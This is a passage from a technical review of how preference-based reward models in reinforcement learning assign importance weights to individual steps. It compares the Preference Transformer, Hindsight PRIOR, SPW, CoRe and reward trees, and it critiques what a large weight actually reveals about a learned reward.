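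They then took 60 segments, half of them new to the model, and found the state with the largest absolute weight in each. They examined these states and their immediate neighbours, then sorted the states into ten categories, seven of which they judged critical to the game.

| What the state shows | Segments | Judged critical? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's ship is destroyed | 15 | Yes |
| The agent has fired, with enemies present | 10 | Yes |
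| Enemies are approaching | 7 | Yes |
| An enemy is destroyed | 7 | Yes |
| Enemies and enemy missiles are approaching | 2 | Yes |
| The agent has fired, with enemies and enemy missiles present | 2 | Yes |
| An enemy is destroyed, with other enemies and missiles present | 2 | Yes |
| The ship is flying through open space | 7 | No |
| The screen is flickering, with no other event | 5 | No |
| The agent has fired into open space | 3 | No |

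The critical categories cover 45 of the 60 states, or 75%. This number is hard to interpret without a comparison. Zhang and Kashima justify the method by arguing that random states are mostly irrelevant, but they didn't sort a random sample of BeamRider states in the same way. "Enemies are approaching" is a broad category for a shooting game, so a random sample might also have scored well. Zhang and Kashima also drew up the categories after seeing the states and did the judging themselves.

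Zhang and Kashima used these failures to look for faults in the reward model and inferred two. First, the model doesn't locate the start of an event accurately. When the agent loses a ship, the weight peaks at a state where the number of remaining lives has already dropped, although the missile hit was the moment that mattered. Second, the model doesn't distinguish between things that happen together. The screen flickers when a ship or an enemy is destroyed, and in five segments the top state showed only flicker.

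The second fault may extend to some of the successes. In Atari benchmarks the ground-truth reward is the change in the game's score, and a player who loses a ship in BeamRider loses no points, so the program that labelled the pairs did not directly penalize a segment for it. Yet the loss of a ship is the largest category in the table. The model may have learned that segments with a lost ship leave less time for scoring. Or it may have learned to respond to flicker, which appears when enemies are destroyed and points are scored, and given lost ships a large weight because they look similar. In that case, the large weights on these 15 states would have the same cause as the five flicker failures. A person sorting the pictures would call the states critical either way, since losing a ship matters to a player.

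### Removing the heavily weighted states

Zhang and Kashima also devised a removal test that doesn't rely on anyone's impression of the pictures. It uses an imitation agent, a network that learns from recordings of an expert policy to copy the expert's action in each state. They reasoned that if a state is important, an agent that has never seen what the expert does there should perform worse.

The test ranks all state-action pairs in the recordings by the absolute value of their weight, deletes the top 10%, trains a new imitation agent on the rest and measures its performance. It repeats this with larger cuts, up to 40%. Zhang and Kashima compare deletion by weight with two other rules, one that deletes pairs at random and one that deletes the pairs with the largest absolute step reward. They use only expert recordings because poor ones contain mistakes, and deleting a mistake could improve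 the agent.

They ran the test on four simulated robots that have to move forward: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They left out BeamRider because the Atari datasets include no expert play. Randomly removing 40% of the data lowered performance by about 10% on Ant and not at all on the other three. This fits a finding in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* that performance stops improving after training on a small fraction of such data. Removing data by weight lowered performance on all four tasks, with significant drops on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah after the first 10% was removed.

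Zhang and Kashima contradict themselves about removal by absolute reward. They write in the text that it had little effect on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and started to work on Hopper only after 20% of the data was gone, but in the plot's caption that it worked only on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Either way, it worked on at most two of the four tasks, fewer than removal by weight.

The contradiction matters because random removal is a weak control. A robot's gait repeats, so when pairs are deleted at random, nearly identical ones survive and the imitation agent can learn from those instead. The weight is a function of the state, and similar states tend to have similar weights. Deleting the top 10% may therefore remove every example of one phase of the gait, such as the landing, and an agent that has never seen a landing would probably fall over whether or not landings are especially important.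 Removal by absolute reward is a better control because the reward is also a function of the state, so this would delete whole groups of similar states too. Deleting the states with the smallest weights would be better still. If that did as much damage, there would be no reason to think the states with the largest weights are special. Zhang and Kashima don't report such a test.

Absolute reward is also a flawed alternative measure of importance, because adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking of states without changing the preferences the model predicts. For example, three states with rewards of −1, 0 and 2 have absolute values of 1, 0 and 2, so the second state ranks last. Adding 1 to every reward gives 0, 1 and 3, so the first state ranks last instead. Ranking states by how far their reward lies from the average would avoid this problem.

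Even with perfect controls, the removal test would measure which states matter for the task. The imitation agent never uses the reward model, so its failures can't show which states affected that model's scores. If the absolute rewards came from the same model as the weights, they measured what each state added to a score more directly than the weights did, yet they did worse in the test. Zhang and Kashima suggest that states with extreme rewards represent the completion of a task, while the decisions that lead there come earlier. For example, if a four-legged robot flips over because it planted a leg badly 15 steps earlier, the flip is the outcome and the leg placement is the decision that led to it. Testing whether the weights are faithful to the reward model requires changing the segments that the model scores.

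The test also can't show whether the weights reflect what a human judge emphasised, because a program labelled the pairs from summed ground-truth rewards.

### The effect on performance

Zhang and Kashima also checked whether the weights and penalties make the reward less useful for training. They used 17 datasets, two for each of the four robots and one for each of nine Atari games, and compared their model with the standard one, in which a single network produces each step reward directly. The policies trained on their rewards scored higher on ten of the 17. (They count nine, leaving out the expert HalfCheetah dataset, where their lead was 0.4%.)

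Most of the differences are small compared with the variation across the five runs. Only three are more than twice their standard error, and the weighted model scored higher in all three: 5,374 against 5,124 on the medium-quality HalfCheetah data, 3,604 against 3,515 on the expert Hopper data, and 21 against −9 in the game Boxing. In some games neither model was useful. In Pong, for example, both scored about −19.9, and the worst possible score is −21.

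So there is no sign of general harm, and little improvement. Zhang and Kashima suspect that their assumption that only a few states are critical does some harm in tasks where the ground-truth reward is dense, meaning nearly every step earns some reward. But their clearest improvement was on HalfCheetah, which has a dense reward.

### Explaining by feature instead of by time

Even a well-tested weight only identifies a moment that mattered, and the reader still has to work out what about it mattered. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, explain a reward by its features, using a decision tree as the reward function. The tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, and all states that reach the same leaf get the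 same reward. A person can read the whole function when the tree has eight or nine leaves.

In one experiment, 62 people compared recordings of simulated tasks, including one in which a car has to drive to a goal. Policies trained on the reward tree learned from these comparisons sometimes reached the goal and at other times made no attempt to. The reason was visible in the tree's rewards. A car got 0.61 per step for being at the goal and 0.05 for being fairly near it, but it could get 0.25 for being far from the goal, in a narrow horizontal corridor and facing away. Leaving the corridor earned a penalty. Bewley and Lecue traced the error to the recordings. The car always started out facing right, and most of the successful attempts had the goal on that side, so the car drove straight ahead and stayed in the corridor. The tree therefore rewarded staying in the corridor, although this was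 only a side effect of success.

This method estimates a score for each whole recording, divides it equally among the steps, and gives each leaf of the tree the average share of the steps that fall into it, so it doesn't identify which steps mattered. In a maze where the agent had to reach some food, the tree learned from people's choices gave a high reward to the entire upper third of the maze. In most recordings where the agent got that far, it went on to reach the food, and Bewley and Lecue think that equal shares could not show that the last part of the journey was necessary. The trained agent solved most of the maze but had no incentive to finish.

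Zhang and Kashima's claim that reward trees cannot scale to complex tasks with many dimensions is only partly right. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) trained trees of about 20 leaves for three aircraft-handling tasks, with a scripted teacher as the judge. They measured how far each policy fell short of one that had the true reward, as a share of the gap between the true-reward policy and a random one. The median shortfall was 12%, 4% and 5% for the trees, while for neural networks it was 1% on one task and zero on the other two. But the trees worked with quantities that people had defined in advance, such as altitude and distance to the other aircraft. A tree would explain very little about a game that offers only pixels, because each split would be a threshold on one pixel.

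Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the thresholds with small image networks, each of which sends a screen left or right with some probability. They interpreted each network by looking at the screens it sent most confidently each way. On BeamRider they found nearly the same confusion as Zhang and Kashima. Their tree gave a reward of 1 to states where the agent was about to hit an enemy and 0 to states where it had just hit one, which makes the screen flash yellow. The screen also flashes yellow when the agent loses a life, and the tree appeared to confuse the two events. Agents trained on these rewards moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired.

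A black-box network trained on the same preferences produced the same behaviour, but only with the tree could Kalra and Brown see signs of it before they trained an agent. The tree also showed that the flash lowered the reward, which a large importance weight on a flickering screen does not show. On BeamRider, the best average score was 323 with the black-box network and 189 with a tree that used one leaf at a time. A tree that blended the rewards of all its leaves reached 237, but blending makes it hard to trace a reward to particular tests. All these scores varied widely between runs.

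## Can importance weights come from somewhere other than preference labels?

A model that learns its own importance weights must learn both the weights and the rewards from the same few hundred labels. Two methods take the weights from another source and impose them on the reward model during training. Hindsight PRIOR gets them from a network that predicts the environment's next state, and Search-Based Preference Weighting gets them from recordings of an expert.

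### Weights from a model that predicts the future

In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) start from psychological research on selective attention, according to which people evaluating a behaviour attend only to the parts they need. They take these parts to be the steps that best summarise what happened, and assume the same steps are the most useful for predicting what comes next. A network can learn to predict this from the agent's experience alone, so it needs no preference labels.

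Their predictor is a world model, a network that estimates the next state from the states and actions so far. It is a transformer, so it has attention values. Verma and Metcalf feed it a segment one step at a time and, at the last step, record how much attention each state and each action in the segment receives. They add the two values for each step and average over the $L$ layers of the network:

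$$w_t=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\text{attn}^{\,l}_{s_t}+\text{attn}^{\,l}_{a_t}\big).$$

The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one. The reward model is a separate, ordinary network with Markovian step rewards, and the segment score is their plain sum $S(\sigma)$. The weights enter only through an extra loss, which pulls each step reward towards its share of the segment's predicted total:

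$$L=L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda L_{\text{prior}},\qquad L_{\text{prior}}=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat r_t-w_t\,S(\sigma)\big)^2.$$

Suppose a segment has four step rewards of 0.5, for a total of 2.0, and the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. The targets are then 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4, which also add up to 2.0. Both sets of rewards fit the label equally well, but the extra loss favours the targets.

The constant $\lambda$ brings the two losses to a similar scale. Verma and Metcalf set it to 1,000 for MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a robot arm opens doors and presses buttons, and to 5 for the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), in which simulated bodies walk or run. Even when $\lambda$ is 1,000, the extra term can be smaller than the preference loss. For example, if every step reward misses its target by 0.02, the mean squared error is 0.0004, so the extra term adds 0.4 to the loss. A model that gives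 even odds on each pair has a preference loss of 0.69.

### How well Hindsight PRIOR works

Verma and Metcalf compared their method with PEBBLE, a standard system that learns the reward and the policy together, and with three of its extensions, SURF, RUNE and MRN. A scripted teacher labelled the pairs. Each score below is a policy's success rate or reward divided by that of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, averaged over the whole of training. The score therefore reflects how quickly the policy learns as well as how good it ends up.

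| Tasks | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld (six tasks) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DMC (three tasks) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

These are gains of 20% and 15% over the average of the four baselines. On MetaWorld, Hindsight PRIOR had the best score on all six tasks. On DMC, most of its advantage over PEBBLE comes from two tasks, and SURF beat it on one of those, a walking-robot task (0.66 against 0.60). Hindsight PRIOR also coped better with bad labels. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong.

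Verma and Metcalf tested whether something other than the attention weights could explain Hindsight PRIOR's gains over PEBBLE. Any extra loss might help by making the rewards more stable, so they trained a version in which every weight was $1/H$. This version did about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better, but worse than Hindsight PRIOR. They also tested whether the reward model benefits from any information about how the environment works. A different extra loss that supplied such information gave a small gain over PEBBLE, less than Hindsight PRIOR's.

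These controls are better than anything Kim and colleagues reported for the Preference Transformer's weights, but comparing attention weights with equal weights doesn't separate the effect of having uneven weights from the effect of which steps get the larger ones. Shuffling the attention weights within each segment would separate them, because it keeps the same weights but assigns them to random steps. Verma and Metcalf don't report such a test. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one for a language-model agent, where shuffling the step weights lowered success from 96.9% to 88.5%.

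They did try to make the weights more uneven by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 and applying a softmax, but performance stayed about the same. This operation always makes the largest weight $e\approx2.7$ times the smallest, so if it did make the weights more uneven, the original ones must have been fairly even.

It is also unclear why a good world model would attend to early steps, since in a Markovian environment the latest state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state. Verma and Metcalf looked at attention in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player's character jumps from a platform to a rope, and found that the network does attend to earlier steps, including the launch. The launch is a sensible summary of the jump, but one hand-picked example can't show that such moments usually get high weights.

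### What the extra loss cannot express

When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the preference labels hardly counted, the system learned nothing. They concluded that concentrating reward on important states isn't enough to learn a task. This is unsurprising given the formula, because if every step reward is zero, the segment's total and all the targets are also zero, and the extra loss is at its minimum.

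Rewards of $\hat r_t=c\,w_t$ also satisfy the extra loss for any constant $c$, positive or negative, because their total is $c$ and each target is $c\,w_t$. So the extra loss on its own doesn't determine whether the important steps are good or bad. It is also hard for rewards that aren't all zero to satisfy the loss on many segments at once. A step's weight depends on the rest of its segment, while its reward depends only on the current state and action, so the same step may have different targets in different segments.

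Another limitation applies even at sensible values of $\lambda$. No weight is negative, so every target $w_t S(\sigma)$ in a segment has the same sign as the segment's total. Suppose a robot blunders on the third of four steps, and the true rewards are 1, 1, −2 and 1. The total is 1. If the world model gives the blunder a weight of 0.4 and the other steps 0.2 each, the targets are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The extra loss then pulls the reward for the blunder above the rewards for the other steps because the blunder was important. In a segment with a negative total, it pulls the reward for an important success below the others.

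Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't solve this problem, even though preferences between segments of equal length allow it because they don't determine the rewards' overall level. If the constant makes every reward positive, the blunder has the smallest reward and needs the smallest weight. If it makes every reward negative, the blunder can have a large weight, but an important success can't. Within any one segment, large weights can therefore mark either good steps or bad steps, but not both.

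The preference loss still pushes down the predicted reward for a blunder when it appears in losing segments, so the trained model may get the sign of that reward right. The benchmarks hardly test this, because the hand-written rewards in MetaWorld and DMC are never negative.

### Weights from an expert's recordings

Gao and colleagues, whose plot of flat step rewards appeared earlier, propose Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW) as a remedy. For each step in a labelled segment, SPW searches a small set of expert recordings for the most similar state and action. Write $u_t$ for the resulting similarity score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which then multiply the step rewards in the segment score:

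$$w_t=\frac{\exp(u_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(u_{t'}/\tau)},\qquad S(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. If three steps have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their weights are 0.46, 0.40 and 0.15 at $\tau=0.7$, and 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26 at $\tau=2$. As $\tau$ grows, all three weights approach one third, which brings back the standard model. Gao and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7, 1, 2 and infinity, and 0.7 gave the best policies.

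Unlike Hindsight PRIOR, SPW has no extra loss and no reward targets, so a step's reward can be positive or negative whatever its weight. The table gives success rates in percent on eight MetaWorld tasks, with 200 scripted labels and policies learned offline. LiRE, an earlier method, uses preferences but no expert recordings. D-REX adds artificial pairs in which an expert recording is preferred to an ordinary one.

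| Task | Equal weights | LiRE | D-REX | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug a peg | 28.4 | 39.6 | 24.0 | 63.2 |
| Close a box | 2.0 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 41.2 |
| Sweep | 23.2 | 28.4 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| Sweep into a hole | 24.8 | 56.0 | 43.2 | 64.4 |
| Pull a handle | 27.4 | 65.4 | 46.4 | 59.0 |
| Turn a dial | 44.0 | 50.4 | 42.4 | 48.4 |
| Open a drawer | 94.8 | 90.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| Pull a lever | 95.2 | 93.2 | 58.8 | 98.4 |
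| Average | 42.5 | 56.1 | 44.9 | 68.7 |

SPW has the best average by a wide margin, although LiRE beat it on two tasks. The comparison with equal weights doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because SPW also has information from an expert. The comparison with D-REX is fairer, and SPW beat it on every task. Similarity to the expert is a poor reward by itself. A method that used it without preferences opened the drawer in only 1.6% of attempts.

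Gao and colleagues also put their weights into Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss. On three tasks with 200 labels, this version averaged 36%, compared with 61% for SPW and 32% for equal weights. They suspect the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss. The sign restriction could cause such a conflict, but nobody has checked whether it caused the gap.

### Do the learned rewards look right?

On the peg task, the ground-truth reward is below 0.05 for more than 40% of steps and high for only a few. SPW reproduced this long-tailed distribution, while the equal-weight model gave most steps a reward of 0.4 to 0.5. Gao and colleagues measured how far each model's reward distribution was from the ground truth using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. It was 0.48 for SPW and 4.46 for the equal-weight model.

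These numbers compare how often each reward value occurs, not which steps receive it. A model that gave the right set of rewards to entirely the wrong steps would have a divergence of zero. The level and scale of learned rewards are also arbitrary, so the divergence depends on how one normalises them. A plot of rewards along individual segments from the box and dial tasks is more relevant evidence, and in it SPW's curve rises and falls with the ground truth. Gao and colleagues also found that the Preference Transformer's reward curve departs from the ground truth. That curve shows the step rewards its policy learns from, so the mismatch doesn't settle whether its importance weights were on the right steps.

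Gao and colleagues also tested SPW with human preferences, using 200 labels from experienced annotators on each of two tasks. SPW closed the box in 56% of attempts, compared with 19% for the Preference Transformer and 2% for D-REX. On sweeping into a hole, the success rates were 70%, 39% and 40%. Gao and colleagues think SPW did well because a few key states drive human preferences and SPW can identify them. But its success rates with scripted labels on the same tasks were not far below, at 41% and 64%, and a scripted teacher doesn't judge by key states. SPW also had expert recordings that the Preference Transformer lacked. The experiment shows that SPW works with human labels, but not that its weights match what the annotators cared about.

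SPW gives a fall a low weight, even if it was the only reason the judge rejected the clip, because experts don't fall over and nothing in their recordings resembles it. In the three-step example above, suppose the third step, with a similarity of 0.1, is the fall. When the clip loses, 85% of the downward push goto the first two steps, where the robot was behaving much like the expert. Other clips can correct the rewards for those two steps, because expert-like steps also appear in clips that win, but the fall's reward gets little correction from any clip. This may matter less for a robot arm, which usually fails by making no progress, than for a robot that walks.

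### Why the rewards were flat in the first place

Gao and colleagues attribute flat rewards to the preference loss, whose gradient shrinks as the preferred segment's predicted reward rises above the other's. SPW's gradient shrinks in the same way, so this can't explain why SPW differs from the standard model. The difference lies in how the weights divide the gradient among the steps. The shrinking may even be useful. When Gao and colleagues combined SPW with LiRE, whose linear preference model doesn't limit the gap between the segments' rewards in the same way, the results were worse than with either method alone. They think the gap grew uncontrollably.

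Giving every step in a segment equal credit can also produce rewards that are wrong instead of flat. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a choice between a risky action, which leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and a safe action, which always leads to a neutral state. If the labelled segments contain too many lucky outcomes, the risky action gets an equal share of the credit for reaching the good state, and the model rates it above the safe one. Weights that put most of the credit on the good state would reduce this error. Weights based on similarity to an expert might do this if the expert chose the safe action.

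### Asking a vision-language model

A newer source of weights is a vision-language model shown the clips. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses such a model to choose the better of two clips and to score individual frames. For MetaWorld, the model receives three frames from each 20-step segment. *CoRe* interpolates the scores for the steps in between and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. An extra loss then pulls the distribution of step rewards within the segment towards the weights, this time using the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of a squared error.

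They tested the reward model with and without the weights, leaving out the reward code that a language model writes in the full system. Average success on seven MetaWorld tasks rose from 42% without the weights to 59% with them. Most of the gain came from three tasks: hammering a nail, inserting a peg and sweeping into a hole. In peg insertion, success rose from 0% to 36%. Three tasks with cloth, rope and water also improved, though the difference for cloth was tiny.

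Ni and colleagues call the weights "state importance", but they prompt the vision-language model to rate only how close each frame is to the completed task, from 0 to 1, and they forbid negative progress. In one example, a cube approaches a hole and drops in, and its three frames score 0.3, 0.6 and 1. In the losing clip, the cube never moves and every frame scores 0.3, so all the weights are equal. If an arm picked up a peg and then dropped it, the drop would get a low weight because the peg would be further from the hole.

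Across ten tasks, the weights had a rank correlation of 0.48 with actual task progress. The learned rewards had a correlation of 0.56 without the weights and 0.77 with them, so combining labels and weights tracked progress better than using either alone. But the extra loss trained the rewards to match estimated progress. The higher correlation is therefore a sign that training worked, not independent evidence that the model learned which moments matter.

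Other work from 2026 uses outside information differently. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) weights the steps of patients' records before a Bradley-Terry model compares patients who went into shock with those who stayed stable. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people give reasons for their choices, and the reward model has to predict both. The reasons provide more information from the judge, but each applies to the whole clip and needn't identify a step. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions of where a reader would look as an extra input to a reward model for text, not as weights on its score. *PAWS* (2026) gives every step in a segment the same weight when it updates the policy, and leaves attention-based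 weights within a segment to future work.

### What weights from outside can explain

Two judges with opposite tastes could label the same clips, each preferring the clips the other rejects. SPW would give the clips identical weights in both cases, because it computes them from the clips and the expert recordings. Hindsight PRIOR's world model would also give identical weights if it had learned from the same experience. The reward models trained on the two judges' labels should still end up nearly opposite, so the weights can't show what either judge liked or what either model learned to reward.

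Verma and Metcalf don't expect the attention to match a person's reward function, since people may have preferences that the world model doesn't capture. They use "critical events" loosely for states that summarise a segment. Their method assumes that these states also matter to people, but they leave testing that assumption to future work.

The weights describe how the reward model was trained. In SPW they show how each label's influence was divided among the steps, and in Hindsight PRIOR and CoRe they show which pattern of step rewards the extra loss encouraged. This can help a developer trace a mistake, such as too high a reward for a fall, to its source. But a plot in which the weights and the learned rewards peak at the same steps is weak evidence for either, because the training procedure encouraged them to agree. The step rewards are more informative where they differ from the weights,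 because there the labels or the limits of the network must have outweighed the prior.

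## What does a large weight say about the reward model?

When a model learns its weights from the preference labels, as the Preference Transformer does, the weights are part of the calculation that produces each segment score. Suppose such a model gives a five-step segment, A, these weights and rewards:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
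| Reward | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | |
| Weight × reward | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.300 | 0.135 | 0.030 | 0.500 |

Dropping step 3 from the average leaves the score at 0.50, although a plot of these weights would spike at step 3 and most readers would take that step for the critical event.

### Taking a step out of the average

A step's weight is the rate at which the score changes with the reward at that step. If the reward at step 3 rose by 0.1 and nothing else changed, the score would rise by 0.06. The same rise at step 4 would add only 0.015. A large weight means that the step's reward could change the score a lot, but whether it did in this segment depends on the reward's value.

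To measure the effect a step had, one can remove it and scale up the other weights so that they add up to one again. The new score is $(S-w_t\hat r_t)/(1-w_t)$, so the change is

$$\Delta S=\frac{S-w_t\hat r_t}{1-w_t}-S=\frac{w_t\,(S-\hat r_t)}{1-w_t}.$$

| Step removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the score | +0.01 | +0.03 | 0 | −0.07 | +0.02 |

The reward at step 3 equals the average of all five, so removing it doesn't change the average. Similarly, a student whose exam mark equals their course average would have the same average without the exam, even if the exam counts for 60%. Step 4 has a quarter of step 3's weight, but its reward is far above the average, and removing it lowers the score more than removing any other step would raise it.

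The difference can change which clip the model favours. Suppose the other clip, B, scores 0.46, so the model favours A. Without step 3, A scores 0.50 and is still ahead, but without step 4 it scores 0.43 and the model favours B.

This formula treats the rewards and the averaged weights as fixed numbers. In the Preference Transformer, each row $i$ of the attention table has its own average reward $z_i$. Removing step $t$ from every row changes the score by the mean of $\alpha_{i,t}(z_i-\hat r_t)/(1-\alpha_{i,t})$ over the rows. This equals the simpler formula when all the rows are alike. When they differ, removing step 3 could change the score only a little, because its reward would be above some row averages and below others, and the effects would partly cancel. If the step were deleted from the segment itself, the network would also recompute the later rewards and all the weights. A similar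 gap between weight and effect has prompted a long debate about attention in language models.

### Shares of the score

The product of weight and reward looks like a better measure than the weight alone, because the products add up to the score. In segment A, step 3 accounts for 60% of the score and step 4 for 27%. But these shares depend on where zero is set on the reward scale.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as it would with a plain sum. The weights add up to one, so every segment score rises by $c$. But the share of step $t$ becomes $w_t(\hat r_t+c)/(S+c)$.

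| Constant added | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −5% | −20% | 60% | 75% | −10% | 0.10 |
| 0 | 3% | 4% | 60% | 27% | 6% | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 4% | 7% | 60% | 21% | 8% | 1.00 |

Subtracting 0.4 gives step 4 the largest share and three other steps negative shares. Subtracting 0.5 makes the score zero, so the shares are undefined. As the constant grows, the shares approach the weights, whatever the rewards are. Step 3 keeps its 60% in every row of the table only because its reward equals the score, which is also why removing it doesn't change the score.

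Training can't determine the constant. If rewards were simply summed, comparing segments of different lengths would help, since the constant would be added more times in the longer segment. With weights that add up to one, even those comparisons don't determine it. Its value then depends on the network's random initial parameters and any penalty on parameter size.

The removal formula avoids this problem because it compares each reward with the segment's own score, and adding a constant raises both equally. Products also need a baseline, and the other segment's score is a natural one for explaining a preference. The products $w_t(\hat r_t-S_B)$ add up to $S_A-S_B$, the difference that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The table gives these products for comparisons with clip B and with a weaker clip, C, which scores 0.30.

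| A compared with | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (0.46) | −0.008 | −0.026 | 0.024 | 0.066 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
| C (0.30) | 0 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.20 |

Against B, most of A's lead comes from step 4. Against C, step 3 contributes the most, because its reward of 0.5 is well above C's average. The weights are the same in both comparisons, since the network computes them from A alone. So we can't tell from a plot of A's weights why A beat a particular clip, even though a critical event is supposed to be the moment that decided the choice between two clips.

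### Events before the spike

So far we have assumed that each reward depends only on its own step. In the Preference Transformer, rewards also depend on earlier steps, and weights depend on the whole segment, so a large weight at one step can result from what happened at an earlier step.

Suppose the robot planted a leg badly at step 2 of segment A, and that a good foothold would have raised the reward at step 3 from 0.5 to 0.7 and changed nothing else. The score would have been higher by $0.60\times0.2=0.12$. This is more than the effect of removing any single step from the average, yet the weight at step 2 is only 0.10. A reader of the plot would look for the cause at step 3, where the bad foothold lowered the reward.

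For a small change to the input at step $j$, the change in the score is approximately

$$\Delta S\approx\sum_{t\ge j}w_t\,\Delta\hat r_t+\sum_{t=1}^{H}(\hat r_t-S)\,\Delta w_t.$$

The first sum covers the rewards at step $j$ and later. The second covers the weights at every step, including earlier ones, because the preference attention layer matches every step with every other. The weight $w_j$ multiplies only one of these terms, so it can be small even when the total effect of step $j$ is large.

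At the extreme, a network could give nearly all the weight to the last step and use that step's reward to score the whole clip. Reward models for language models usually work this way. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes the standard design, in which training uses only the model's output at the final token (a word or part of a word) of a response. If a robot reward model worked like this, its weights would spike at the end of every clip, whatever had happened in it.

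The same problem affects the plots from the maze task. The spike at the flip could come from a model that responds to the flip, to the bad foothold before it, or to both.

### What the policy learns from

Kim and colleagues train the policy on the step rewards and discard the weights, so the policy can end up preferring the segment that the model ranks lower. Let clip B have these values:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
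|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Weight × reward | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The model predicts that the judge prefers A, by 0.50 to 0.46. But the rewards add up to 2.6 in B and only 2.2 in A, so a policy that learns from them gains more by behaving as in B. The example ignores discounting and the longer history available in a full episode, but including them would not remove the problem. The weights help to explain why the model ranks A first, but predicting what the policy will do requires looking at the rewards it receives.

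The undetermined constant also matters here, because the level of the rewards can decide whether the agent ends the episode, as in the earlier example of a task with a goal. Kim and colleagues shift and rescale the learned rewards before policy learning, using the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset, so the level partly depends on a step after the reward model's training. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* analyses the level's effect using loops, sequences of steps that return to the state they started from. The agent can collect reward forever by repeating a loop with a positive total reward, but does better to finish if every loop has a negative total.

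The paper tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using artificial preferences based on regret. It compared using the learned step values as rewards for a reinforcement learning algorithm with taking the highest-valued action in each state. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes including labelled segments that continue after the end of the episode with steps whose true reward is zero. This moves the learned values towards a fixed level. It would also make the sign of a step reward easier to interpret, because zero would then be the value of having finished.

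*PAWS* directly tests whether values learned from whole segments are reliable for single steps. Following the regret model, it trains a function that gives each step an advantage, a measure of how good the action was compared with the best one available, and adds up the advantages to get a segment score. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more emphasis on the better ones. The emphasis on an action depends on the total for its whole segment in one version and on the value of that single step in the other.

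The table gives average success rates on ten robot-arm tasks, for two kinds of network.

| Labels | Network | Segment totals | Single-step values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Small ordinary network | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Small ordinary network | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

In another experiment, *PAWS* kept the trained function fixed and changed only the length of the segments used for the policy update. Success fell from 78% with 64-step segments to 76% with 32 steps, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. *PAWS* also compared how the trained policies and an expert policy ranked the segments. The rank correlation with the expert was 0.22 for policies trained on segment totals and 0.05 for policies trained on single-step values.

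So the step values were a worse guide than their sums, although even the better correlation was low. *PAWS* attributes the gap to training on segments but using the values on single steps. Noise could also explain it, because errors in 64 step values partly cancel when summed. The datasets favour sums too, because they mix recordings from four policies of different skill, so a good segment mostly contains good actions. *PAWS* says single-step values would probably do better if action quality varied independently from step to step. This comparison doesn't test attention weights, but the Preference Transformer's policy also relies on single-step values from a model trained on whole segments. That policy averaged 50% with 50 labels and 74% with 500.

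### The same preferences with equal weights

A model with a large weight at step 3 and a model with equal weights at every step can predict exactly the same preferences. For segments of a fixed length $H$, one can construct the second model from the first.

Let $F_t$ be the score that the original model gives to the first $t$ steps of a segment on their own, and set $F_0=0$. Now give every step a weight of $1/H$ and replace its reward by $H$ times the change in the score when that step is added:

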